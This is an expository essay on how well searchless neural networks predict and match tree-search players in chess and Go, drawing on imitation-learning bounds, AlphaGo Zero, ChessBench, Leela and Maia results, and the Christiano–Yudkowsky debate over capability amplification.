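Errors can do less damage in a chess game than in Ross and Bagnell's worst case because the game has only one result. An error can lose at most one point, however early it comes. Over 40 moves with a 1 per cent error rate, the average loss is therefore at most 40 × 0.01, or 0.40 points a game.

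*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses a slightly tighter limit: the loss is at most the range of possible results multiplied by the probability that the copier and the expert disagree at least once in a game. If the disagreements are independent, the two agree on all 40 moves with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, so the copier loses at most 0.33 points a game. An exact copier would average 0.50 points a game against the expert. This one would average at least 0.17, which puts it at most about 280 Elo points behind.

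The same inequality, applied in reverse, gives the least disagreement that a gap in strength implies. A player who scores only 0.10 against the search, and is thus about 380 Elo points weaker, must disagree with it on at least one move in at least 40 per cent of games. An average error rate only slightly above 1 per cent a move could account for that. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a much weaker player predicting almost all of a stronger player's moves, as long as its few errors are serious.

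It makes no difference whether we measure the probability of a disagreement in the expert's games or in the copier's. Until the first disagreement the two games are identical, so the copier has not yet wandered into unfamiliar territory. Foster and colleagues use this symmetry to improve on the quadratic bound. They study a copier that learns by minimising the log loss, which is the cross-entropy in AlphaGo Zero's training when the target is a single move. If the expert's choices are not random and the possible policies form a finite set that includes the expert's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

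$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of results, $|\Pi|$ is the number of possible policies, and $n$ is the number of expert games in the training data. The number of moves in a game has dropped out, provided that the policy uses the same adjustable numbers at every move, as a policy network does. When the expert chooses partly at random, the loss generally shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of $n$. In tests with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not increase the copier's loss.

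For large networks, the bound is too loose to be of much use. A network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. The formula would then require about 1.8 billion games to guarantee a loss below 0.1 points, whereas AlphaGo Zero's longer run produced 29 million. The bound also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert's policy exactly. If the expert is a tree search, this means assuming that a single pass through the network can do what hundreds of simulations do, which anyone who accepts the resource reading will deny. Foster and colleagues also give guarantees for sets of policies that do not include the expert's, but they leave a thorough study of that case to others.

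### Forty moves at forty per cent

Now suppose the copier disagrees with the search in 40 per cent of positions. The probability that they agree for a whole game is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. The limit on the loss is then almost a whole point, which is the most any player could lose. We therefore cannot infer anything about how well this copier plays from its accuracy alone.

We can still use the performance difference lemma to calculate the copier's score against the search if we know how much each disagreement lowers it. An average game has 16 disagreements. If 15 are between equally good moves and the other loses 0.05 points, the copier scores 0.45, which makes it only about 35 Elo points weaker than the search. If each of the 16 loses 0.02 points, the copier scores 0.18 and is about 260 Elo points weaker, with the same 60 per cent accuracy.

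A copier with 99 per cent accuracy can even be weaker than one that disagrees with the search more often. Suppose its errors are rare blunders, and the first one in any game turns an even position into a lost one. It blunders in 33 per cent of games and loses half a point each time, an average of 0.17 points a game. It therefore scores about 0.33 against the search, which makes it roughly 120 rating points weaker. The copier that disagreed with the search 16 times a game, almost always harmlessly, was 35 points weaker.

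This measure scores each disagreement as if the search took over afterwards. A sharp attacking move may therefore count as no loss, because the search would handle the complications correctly, even though the copier might not. The copier's later mistakes are then counted at the positions where it makes them, although a quieter move would have avoided those positions.

### Equal strength without equal moves

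A player can be as strong as the search without being able to predict it, because several moves often have equal value. The converse of the copying argument is therefore false. Two perfect players are equally strong, but if every turn offers two equally good moves and each player chooses at random, they agree on a move half the time and on 40 moves in a row about once in a trillion games. Similarly, the friend driving to the airport in *Belief in Intelligence* could set out from a different house, make completely different turns and still arrive on time.

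In the exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky goes further and says that imitating something exactly is generally harder than surpassing it. A Go program that could beat Shuusaku, the nineteenth-century Japanese master, would be easier to build, he argues, than one whose imitation of him could fool a scholar. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because they would need all of the calculator's abilities as well as their own.

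A network sometimes fails to match a search because the search found something the network missed. Other failures come from arbitrary features of the search, such as which of two equally good moves happened to receive more visits. A network that learned these features would predict the search more accurately without playing any better.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano became interested in AlphaGo Zero because of his own proposal for training safe AI systems. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) describes the network's priors as learning "to predict what AlphaGo will eventually decide to do". The aim is to pick good moves directly, without the 1,600 steps of search.

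Christiano wanted to use the same two steps outside games. In the first, amplification, a system calls a weak policy many times to reach a better judgment than one call would give. In the second, distillation, the weak policy learns to produce that judgment directly. In AlphaGo Zero, the weak policy is the network and the amplification is tree search. Elsewhere, the weak policy might be a question-answering system that splits a question into parts and answers each separately. Christiano wanted such a system because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead moves towards a policy that further search would no longer change. If "thinking longer" improved a policy while preserving its aims, one could train a very capable system without writing down the reward.

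The essay does not discuss Vinge's Principle. It is consistent with the ability reading but fits poorly with the resource reading, because its scheme depends on replacing many calls with one. A commenter pointed out one advantage that Go has over Christiano's wider proposal. A game of Go always ends with a winner, even if both sides play badly, and this keeps the network's estimates tied to real results. A system that learns to predict the outcome of its own longer thinking may have no such check.

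Yudkowsky also responded to AlphaGo Zero, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He calls its training "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification", but the piece is about how quickly AI systems can improve. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that progress would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky replies that AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after three days of playing itself, without using centuries of human Go knowledge. He doesn't discuss in this piece what the network's success at predicting a search means for his own principle.

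Yudkowsky comes closer to the point in his exchange with Christiano, where he says that learning can "capture and foreshorten" some, but not all, of what a short search finds. Putting the trained network back into the search imitates a longer search. The result is stronger than the original search but weaker than one that really was that long. Yudkowsky therefore accepts that a network can do part of a search's work with less computation, which makes it hard to attribute the resource reading to him.

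He also gives an example where he expects the method to fail. Suppose a network plays Go a little better each time it runs over its own internal state, up to some limit. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state after 100 runs, then continue from there for another 200 and train again. The shortcut still can't play better than that limit, and the training uses no game results that could correct it. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than the original agent would with unlimited time to think. He didn't think this was a serious objection, because people who think for long enough do reach good answers to the questions that matter.

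The two also agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic, but they disagreed about how much to trust an imperfect imitation. Yudkowsky argued that this depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy of Christiano identical to him except for being 5 IQ points less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that a human judge couldn't tell from the original might differ from him in any way people can't detect. Counting mismatches is a poor guide to safety, just as it is to playing strength in chess.

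Yudkowsky's later essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) applies similar reasoning to GPT models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. He argues that predicting a particular text can take more intelligence than writing a realistic one. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a predictor working from left to right has to factorise each product, which is infeasible when the primes are large. Another example is an actress who plays you so well that she makes your mistakes. She has to work out which mistakes you would make, but she needn't be prone to them herself.

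In the prime-number example, the writer has information that the predictor lacks. A policy network has the same information as the search, apart from any random draws. Another of Yudkowsky's examples does apply to policy networks. People spend hours or days on some of the text that GPT-4 has to predict, but GPT-4 must predict each piece in a fixed number of steps, which he guesses is about 200. A policy network also has to predict in one pass what a search took many passes to work out.

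Reviewers on the forum where the essay appeared accepted that learning to predict text keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but they objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter replied that playing chess and calculating the digits of pi also reward improvement beyond that level, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. Another reader suggested that a task has a definite difficulty only once we say how well someone must perform it. Predicting text almost perfectly, for example, is much harder than predicting it well enough to pass for a typical person. Similarly, a policy network might match half of a search's moves long before it could match all of them, and only a network that matched them all would satisfy the first premise of the copying argument.

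## How much of the search's strength the network keeps

The Hex network that learned from a fixed search ended up about as strong as that search. In chess and Go, networks are still weaker than the searches that use them. When a tournament includes the same network with and without search, the version with search is rated several hundred points higher in chess and about two thousand points higher in Go.

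### AlphaGo Zero without its search

After AlphaGo Zero's forty-day training run, Silver and colleagues held a tournament among Go programs that allowed 5 seconds per move. They entered AlphaGo Zero both with its search and as a raw network, which evaluated each position once and played the move with the highest probability. Three other versions of AlphaGo and some older programs also took part.

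| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

The raw network almost matched AlphaGo Fan, a program that used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. The network was rated 89 Elo points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of about 37 per cent against AlphaGo Fan.

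Against AlphaGo Zero with search, the deficit is 2,130 points, and the Elo formula gives the raw network an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{2130/400}} \approx \frac{1}{211{,}000}.$$

We can safely conclude that the raw network would almost never win, but not that it would win once in 211,000 games. Nobody has played enough games to check that figure, and the rating difference behind it is inferred from a series of results against players in between. The least reliable step is the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, where the formula predicts one win for AlphaGo Lee in about 630 games. If a match that lopsided produces no upsets, the results show only that the gap is large, and the estimate of its exact size depends on the rating program's assumptions.

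Small rating differences are more trustworthy than large ones. AlphaGo Zero's tournament rating was 327 points above AlphaGo Master's. In a separate 100-game match with two-hour time controls, AlphaGo Zero won 89 to 11, which corresponds to a difference of 363 points.

Silver and colleagues knew that ratings based on a program's games against related programs come out too high. They therefore fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at previously published values, and added the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. The choice of reference players can change a rating greatly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates AlphaZero's rating, at 800 simulations a move, on the Go Ratings scale, which ranks professional players. Three different calculations give 3,813, 3,419 and 3,174.

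The tournament also gave AlphaGo Zero's search more time than it had in training. At its training speed, the search would run about 20,000 simulations in 5 seconds, instead of the 1,600 used in training. The 2,130-point gap is therefore between the network and a search about twelve times longer than the one it had learned to predict. The gap between the network and the training search is presumably smaller, but the tournament did not include that search.

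### A chess network trained on Stockfish

A fixed teacher makes a cleaner test, because it doesn't change as the network learns. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 as the teacher. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. The dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion moves, each with a win percentage from Stockfish. The test positions came from 1,000 games played the following month. About 15 per cent of these positions also appeared in the training set, mostly from the opening.

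Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network that language models use, to predict three different things:

- Action values. The network takes a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's win percentage for that move. To play, it rates every legal move and makes the one with the highest prediction.
- State values. The network takes a position alone and predicts its win percentage. To play, it rates the position after each legal move and chooses the one that is worst for the opponent.
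- Best moves, also called behavioural cloning. The network takes a position and predicts which move Stockfish rated highest. To play, it runs once and makes the most probable move.

Only the network that predicts best moves is a policy network. A player that uses either kind of value has to run its network once for each legal move, or about 30 times a turn. This takes more computation per move than a policy network of the same size, but the player still counts as searchless because it never considers the opponent's replies one by one.

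In a comparison of small networks with 9 million parameters each, the action-value player chose Stockfish's top move in 63.0 per cent of test positions, the state-value player in 58.5 per cent and the best-move player in 56.7 per cent. None of them could have reached 100 per cent, because when Stockfish rated several moves equally, only one of them, picked arbitrarily, was labelled best in the dataset and counted as correct.

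The action-value network also had about 30 times as many training examples, since each position supplies one for every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each network. The two value players were then equally strong, and both were about 250 to 265 Elo points stronger than the best-move player. They suggest this is likely because a best-move label contains no information about how good the other moves were. They expect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would largely close this gap, but they did not test it. AlphaGo Zero trains its network on such a distribution, the share of the search's visits that each move received.

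For their main tournament, Ruoss and colleagues entered action-value networks trained on the whole dataset. They also entered three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. One version ran 400 simulations a move, and the other two did not search. Each pair of players met 400 times, starting from standard openings.

| Player | Policy network only | Highest value among legal moves | With search |
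|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | – | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These gaps give expected scores against the networks' searching counterparts of about 9 per cent for the ChessBench network, 2 per cent for AlphaZero's policy network and 4 per cent for Leela's. Using the value output to evaluate every legal move recovers 215 of the lost points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

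Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing the engines, since they differ in training and in the information they receive. The Stockfish in the table also had the unusual constraint of spending 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones. When it could divide roughly the same total time freely among the moves, it rated 2935, which is 636 points above the network.

Larger networks did better, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the size from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and increasing it again to 270 million added only 40 more. It is unclear whether an even larger network would match its teacher.

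The chess gaps are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, but this doesn't mean that chess networks keep more of the search. The chess searches used 400 simulations, not thousands. Chess also allows draws, which reduce rating differences by giving the weaker player half a point.

### Grandmaster strength against people

In blitz games on Lichess, where each side has only a few minutes, the same 270-million-parameter player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 over 174 games against people. Over 228 games mostly against other programs, it reached only 2299. The tournament ratings in the table are anchored to this lower figure.

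Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, people tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off a winning position. Second, people and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so they form largely separate rating pools. Third, programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that the network played aggressively and often sacrificed pieces, which worked very well against people. In most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes.

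The player also had help from Stockfish on Lichess. When it rated all of its five best moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, it played the one Stockfish preferred. Its results in won positions therefore partly reflect Stockfish's choices.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't justify the word "grandmaster" and prefer "master". They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested a searchless network at the slow time limits of classical chess. Outside online blitz, the only result against people is a five-game exhibition with a player rated 2100.

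Leela's policy network has a similar online record. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a Lichess bot that used only this network passed a rating of 2600 in both blitz and rapid chess, well below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

### Newer networks

The strongest searchless chess player so far comes from the Leela project. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adjusts how the squares influence one another to suit the position. They trained a 191-million-parameter version, Leela-CF, on games that Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move.

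Monroe and colleagues copied Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, with 200 games for each pair of players, and kept the rating of the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network at 2299. Leela-CF was rated 2374 when it used only its policy and 2466 when it tried its value output on every legal move. An older Leela network of about the same size was rated 2096 with the first method and 2168 with the second. Leela-CF's policy, which runs once a turn, was therefore rated 75 points higher than the ChessBench network, which runs about 30 times a turn.

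Monroe and colleagues did not enter a searching player in their tournament, so their results don't show how far Leela-CF's policy falls short of one. If the two tournaments are roughly comparable, its policy is still about 480 points weaker than the earlier version of Leela with 400 simulations. Their small networks, with about 4 million parameters, predicted the search's most visited move in 57 to 59 per cent of positions, much like the small ChessBench networks. Here too, no network could reach 100 per cent, because Leela's games against itself involve some randomness and many positions have more than one best move.

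These policy ratings are for players that always make the most probable move. Drawing moves at random from the same probabilities makes a player much weaker. Miłosz and colleagues started with the network Leela-CF and held a tournament in which every player drew its moves at random. One version of the network favoured the most probable moves more strongly when its prediction of the result was more certain. This change alone raised its rating by 361 ± 29 points.

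In Go, the best evidence on newer networks comes from KataGo, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero's method. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites an estimate of 2,738 on the Go Ratings scale for a KataGo network limited to one visit, which means no search. A later KataGo network with 64 visits was rated 3,951, a level the paper describes as superhuman. Some of that 1,213-point difference must come from the later network's extra training rather than from search. The paper's estimates are based on games among several KataGo networks at many visit counts, so they don't depend on a few very unequal matches. The 2,738 rating can't be compared with the 3,055 of AlphaGo Zero's raw network, because the two scales have different reference players.

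### What the searchless players get wrong

A forced mate is a useful test because the rules determine which moves are correct. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela-CF's policy on 20,000 puzzles for each length of mate from one move to four, and on 4,465 puzzles with mate in exactly five. The network got credit for a puzzle only if every move it chose preserved the forced mate, but any move that did so was accepted.

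| Moves to forced mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (%) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |
| Correct first move, estimated (%) | 99.9 | 99 | 94 | 83 | 75 |

Longer mates require more correct moves, so some decline is inevitable. The second row separates this effect from the difficulty of seeing further ahead by estimating how often the network finds the first move. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network solves 77.2 per cent of them. It solves 58.0 per cent of mates in five overall, so it must find the first move in about 75 per cent of them (58.0 / 77.2). The other estimates use the same calculation, and they suggest that the first move itself gets harder to find as the mate gets longer.

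A player who misses a mate can often still win more slowly. But searching opponents exploit this kind of error, and it is consistent with the single blunders that decided most of the ChessBench player's losses.

Another weakness comes mainly from missing information rather than from the lack of search. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but ChessBench networks receive only the current position, which doesn't show whether it has occurred before. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that rates any move completing a threefold repetition at 50 per cent, but the player still couldn't plan to avoid being forced into one. Leela-CF also receives the previous seven positions, with any repetitions marked.

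The ChessBench player also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish reports the number of moves to a forced mate, but ChessBench discards that number and labels every forced mate as a 100 per cent win. In one game the 9-million-parameter player could have mated in three moves but chose a line that mated in five. It had no memory of its previous choices either, so it could keep switching between winning plans without completing any, and sometimes it drew or lost.

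Play also weakens in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, where each side's back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, the 9-million-parameter player was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz but only 1539 in this version, mostly against other programs. The pieces move by almost the same rules, so much of what the player had learned must have depended on the kinds of position that arise from the usual start.

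### Limited depth

Leela-CF uses the same 15 layers whether the mate is in one or in five, while a search can follow a promising line for as many moves as its time allows. The network's limited depth is therefore a natural explanation for the results on forced mates.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) provides direct evidence that later layers matter. In tournaments between players that took their moves from successive layers of a Leela network, playing strength rose quickly over the early layers, reached a long plateau, and rose again over the last layers. The complete network scored 97 per cent against the rest of the field when every player made its most probable move.

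More layers don't help indefinitely, though. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small network while keeping its number of parameters fixed. It matched Stockfish's move in 51.5 per cent of positions with 2 layers, 44.3 per cent with 4, 60.7 per cent with 8, 61.6 per cent with 16 and 61.2 per cent with 32. The deeper networks had to be narrower, which may have cancelled the benefit of extra depth, so the experiment doesn't rule out depth as the limit for large networks.

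The network has enough layers to find some of the mates it misses. Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela-CF further without adding layers, and its success rate on mates in four rose from 77 to about 81 per cent. In most positions where the original network chose wrongly, the solution was already its second choice, so a small change in the probabilities was enough to correct many of these errors.

### Learning from a search that plays differently

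Miłosz and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the network's training targets. These are the search's visit counts, which are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player without search. They are noisy partly because they reflect the search's exploration as well as its final evaluation. A move that is good for a player with search may also be bad for one without it. A player with search can safely enter a position where only one narrow line of play wins, because it will search again on the next turn and find that line. The network may copy the first move and then fail to find the moves that follow.

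They also point to the problem Ross and Bagnell described, in which a copier's mistakes lead it into unfamiliar positions. Leela's training games include few such positions because the players search at every turn. The problem doesn't apply in quite the same way to ChessBench, whose positions come from human games and so include the aftermath of many mistakes, but its network still fell 412 points short of its teacher.

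Training a network on the results of its own play without search should reduce both problems. Miłosz and colleagues tried this with Leela-CF. The network played against itself without search, and training made a move more likely if the resulting position looked better than expected. To keep the network from settling on one line of play, training also penalized it for dropping moves that the original network had rated highly.

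The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52 per cent. Even this small gain is probably an overestimate, because it is the highest among many versions. If the noisy targets and unfamiliar positions explained most of a gap of several hundred points, we might have expected a bigger gain. But the extra training lasted only 2,000 steps, after about 6 million in the original run, so longer training could help more.

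The new version could not recover moves to which the original network gave almost no probability. Among the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the new version fixed about 41 per cent of those where the original had given the solution a probability above 0.3, and none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05. A network that learns only from its own play has to try a move before it can learn that the move is good. A tree search can reach a low-probability move by following the consequences of its alternatives, which gives it an advantage as a teacher even though its visit counts are noisy.

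### A better network also improves the search

Improving the network may not close the gap, because the search uses the same network, so a better one also strengthens the search. When Silver and colleagues replaced AlphaGo Lee's network design with a newer one, trained on the same games, the program with search gained more than 600 points.

Monroe and colleagues tested the full Leela engine with Leela-CF and with the older network. They played 2,000 games at each of three time limits, which allowed the older version roughly 160,000, 320,000 and 640,000 simulations over a whole game. Switching to Leela-CF strengthened the engine by 112, 111 and 105 points at the three limits, compared with 278 points in policy-only play. The player without search improved more, which suggests that the gap between it and the full engine narrowed. But the two sets of figures come from different games, and about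 half of the engine games were draws, so any estimate of how much the gap narrowed would be unreliable.

The searching player can also increase its lead by searching for longer, with no change to the network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* collects figures showing that AlphaZero gained 1,040 points in Go when its search grew from 800 to 16,000 simulations a move, or about 240 points for each doubling. The size of the gap therefore depends on the length of the search. Leela's policy network, for instance, falls 566 points short of a search with 400 simulations, and would fall further short of a longer one.

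## Where prediction and playing strength separate

A network's accuracy at predicting moves is not a reliable measure of its playing strength. Researchers have found several cases where one improved while the other stayed the same or got worse. Most of these cases don't contradict Vinge's Principle, which is only about a weaker agent predicting a stronger one. The principle doesn't imply, for example, that a grandmaster can predict a beginner's next blunder.

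### Predicting human Go players

The original AlphaGo started from a network trained to predict human players' moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human player's move in 57.0 per cent of test positions, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. The researchers also saved networks of several sizes at different stages of training, put each one into AlphaGo's search, and played the result against the match version of AlphaGo. Over this range of networks, small gains in accuracy brought large gains in strength, although the strength measured was that of the network combined with search.

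They then trained a copy of the network to win. It started from the same weights but learned only from the results of games against earlier versions of itself, with no reward for matching human moves. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. Some of that lead may not come from choosing better moves. In these games the copy sampled its moves from its own probabilities, and presumably the original did too. Sampling hurts a network that spreads its probability over many moves, and training to win tends to concentrate the probability on fewer.

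AlphaGo played better when its search took its priors from the network trained to predict human moves than when it took them from the stronger network trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more good options to explore, while training to win favours a single best move. The value network, however, worked better when it learned from the stronger network's games.

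Silver and colleagues used AlphaGo Zero to make a more direct comparison. They trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS. This network was better than AlphaGo Zero's at predicting professionals' moves and who won their games. But within 24 hours of starting from random weights, the self-taught player had beaten the human-trained one, with both using search. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero was learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

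In another experiment in the same work, merging AlphaGo Lee's separate policy and value networks into one slightly lowered accuracy on professionals' moves but added about 600 Elo points. The merged network needed less computation, and serving both purposes seems to have given it a more generally useful representation of the board. But both designs had learned from AlphaGo Zero's searches, and accuracy was measured on human moves, so we can't tell whether the merged network was any worse at predicting the search.

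None of this conflicts with the principle. Once AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the professionals, it was a stronger player failing to predict weaker ones. The 2016 network is more relevant because it was presumably weaker than the best of the people it imitated. Its playing strength rose with its prediction accuracy.

### Strong engines are poor at predicting weak players

Chess gives a much larger sample of weak players. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, collected games between Lichess players in nine rating groups, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 test positions in each group. They measured how often various engines chose the move the person had played. They also trained networks, called Maia, on 12 million games from each group.

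| Program | Best accuracy in any rating group |
|---|---|
| Leela, early in its training | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, searching 1 move deep | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 5 moves deep | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, 15 moves deep | 41.1% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

(A "move" in the Stockfish rows is a move by one side.) Chess sites commonly weaken an engine for human opponents by limiting how deep it searches, but this didn't make Stockfish play more like a weak person. An engine limited to a shallow search makes plenty of mistakes, but different ones from those people make. Of the Stockfish versions, the one that searched deepest predicted players' moves best at almost every level, even though it plays far better than they do. Each version was also more accurate on 1900-rated players than on 1100-rated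 ones.

Each Maia network predicted moves best for players close to the level it had trained on. Maia also predicted bad blunders better than Leela did, so its advantage extended beyond positions with an obvious good move. Letting Maia search with just ten simulations a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search steered it away from errors that the human player went on to make.

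Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on the same Chessformer design as Leela-CF, currently performs best at this task. It takes both players' ratings as input along with the position, so one network covers every level. On 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, it matched the human move 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for its predecessor, Maia-2, and 51.6 per cent for the original Maia networks.

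How well does such a predictor play? Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, a report on a chess network that follows written descriptions of a playing style, measured this for many public models. Each played 1,000 games against a Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, always making its most probable move. Where a model asks for the players' ratings, Badanin entered 2800 for both sides. Maia-3 came out at 2271 and Maia-2 at 1657, so five points of accuracy went with more than 600 points of strength. The 270-million-parameter ChessBench network, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations and never tried to predict people, reached 2505. (These ratings belong to Stockfish's own scale and can't be compared with Lichess ratings or with the tournament ratings given earlier.)

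Among networks that predict people, the better predictor was also the better player, but some much stronger players predict people badly. This is consistent with the principle, and perhaps what it implies. Predicting a weak player requires knowing which mistakes that player will make, and being good at chess doesn't provide that knowledge.

### Outplaying everyone in the training data

A network can also play better than all the people it learned to predict. Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this "transcendence". In a paper of that name, they trained networks on games by players rated up to a fixed limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500 when they stuck closely to their most probable moves. A network with a limit of 1500 did not similarly outplay the people it learned from. Badanin rates one of their 1500-limit networks at 1733, but again on Stockfish's scale,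 so the figure doesn't show that it played better than those people.

This happens because choosing the most probable move works like a vote. Suppose three players, Ann, Ben and Cal, supply all the training games, and positions come in three equally common kinds, each with one good move and one tempting mistake. Ann always makes the mistake in the first kind, Ben in the second and Cal in the third, and each plays the other two kinds correctly. Every player is therefore right two thirds of the time.

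A network that isn't told who is playing learns to give the good move a probability of 2/3 and the mistake 1/3, in all three kinds of position. If it draws its moves at random from these probabilities, it is right two thirds of the time, just like the players. If it always makes the most probable move, it is right every time. Lower temperatures take it from one to the other. At a temperature of 0.5 we square the probabilities and rescale them, so the good move gets

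$$\frac{(2/3)^2}{(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2} = 0.80,$$

and at a temperature of 0.25 it gets 0.94.

The vote helps only if most of the voters are right. In a fourth kind of position, Ann and Ben might both make the same mistake. The network would then give that mistake a probability of 2/3 and play it every time, whereas drawing moves at random from those probabilities would find the good move one time in three. Zhang and colleagues therefore stress that the data must be varied, so that different players make mistakes in different positions.

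In the earlier example with three kinds of position, telling the network who is playing lets it predict every move, raising its accuracy from 67 to 100 per cent. But if it plays the moves it predicts for Ann, it repeats her mistakes and is right only two thirds of the time. Better prediction leads to worse play here because the network has learned which player makes which errors and can no longer average them out.

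This example undermines the idea that a network can at best equal its teacher. It doesn't test the principle, because the players in it are weaker than the network. A search can make erratic mistakes too, especially if it judges positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Averaging out those mistakes may be part of why Anthony and colleagues' Hex network was competitive with the search it had imitated.

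### Predicting Nakamura

Something like the case of Ann has occurred in practice, with a player far stronger than the network. Badanin took a general network trained on human games and tuned a separate copy to each of 14 leading players, past and present. For the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, tuning raised the network's accuracy on games of his that it had not seen from 54.1 to 57.2 per cent, but its rating against Stockfish fell from 1890 to 1850.

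Of the 14 copies, the copy of Nakamura moved furthest towards its player's style and lost the most strength. Badanin concludes that fitting one person's style more closely makes a copy weaker against an engine. Part of the reason may be that a copy can reproduce a player's move without being able to find the follow-up, as described in the last section.

The evidence for a loss is weak, since the ratings are uncertain by about 20 points each way and one copy out of 14 could drop this far partly by luck. The other copies stayed within about 20 points of the general network's rating, though nearly all of them became more accurate.

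This result bears on the principle because the weaker player got better at predicting the stronger one without getting any stronger. It counts against a loose version of the learning reading, which holds that every gain in predicting a better player must be a gain in ability. The reading as stated concerns a predictor that succeeds, and a network that misses more than 40 per cent of Nakamura's moves falls far short of success.

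### Where search helps to predict people

Looking ahead can make a predictor much more accurate on the strongest human players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds a second network to a smaller version of Maia-3, whose weights stay fixed. The second network adjusts the probabilities of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, using Stockfish's evaluation of each. On blitz games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent.

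To find out how much of this came from the search, Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the log loss of the predictions by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6 per cent above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake the player had avoided. Evaluations from Leela worked about as well, except above 3000, where they helped less.

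Carlson argues that search matters only for players whose calculation goes beyond what Maia-3 has already learned, noting that the full system improved on Maia-3 by less than 1 per cent for players rated 2500 to 2800. But below 2800, Carlson ran Stockfish only on the slower "rapid" games, which make up a few per cent of the positions. The system had no search results for nearly all the other positions, so the small gain doesn't show where search starts to help.

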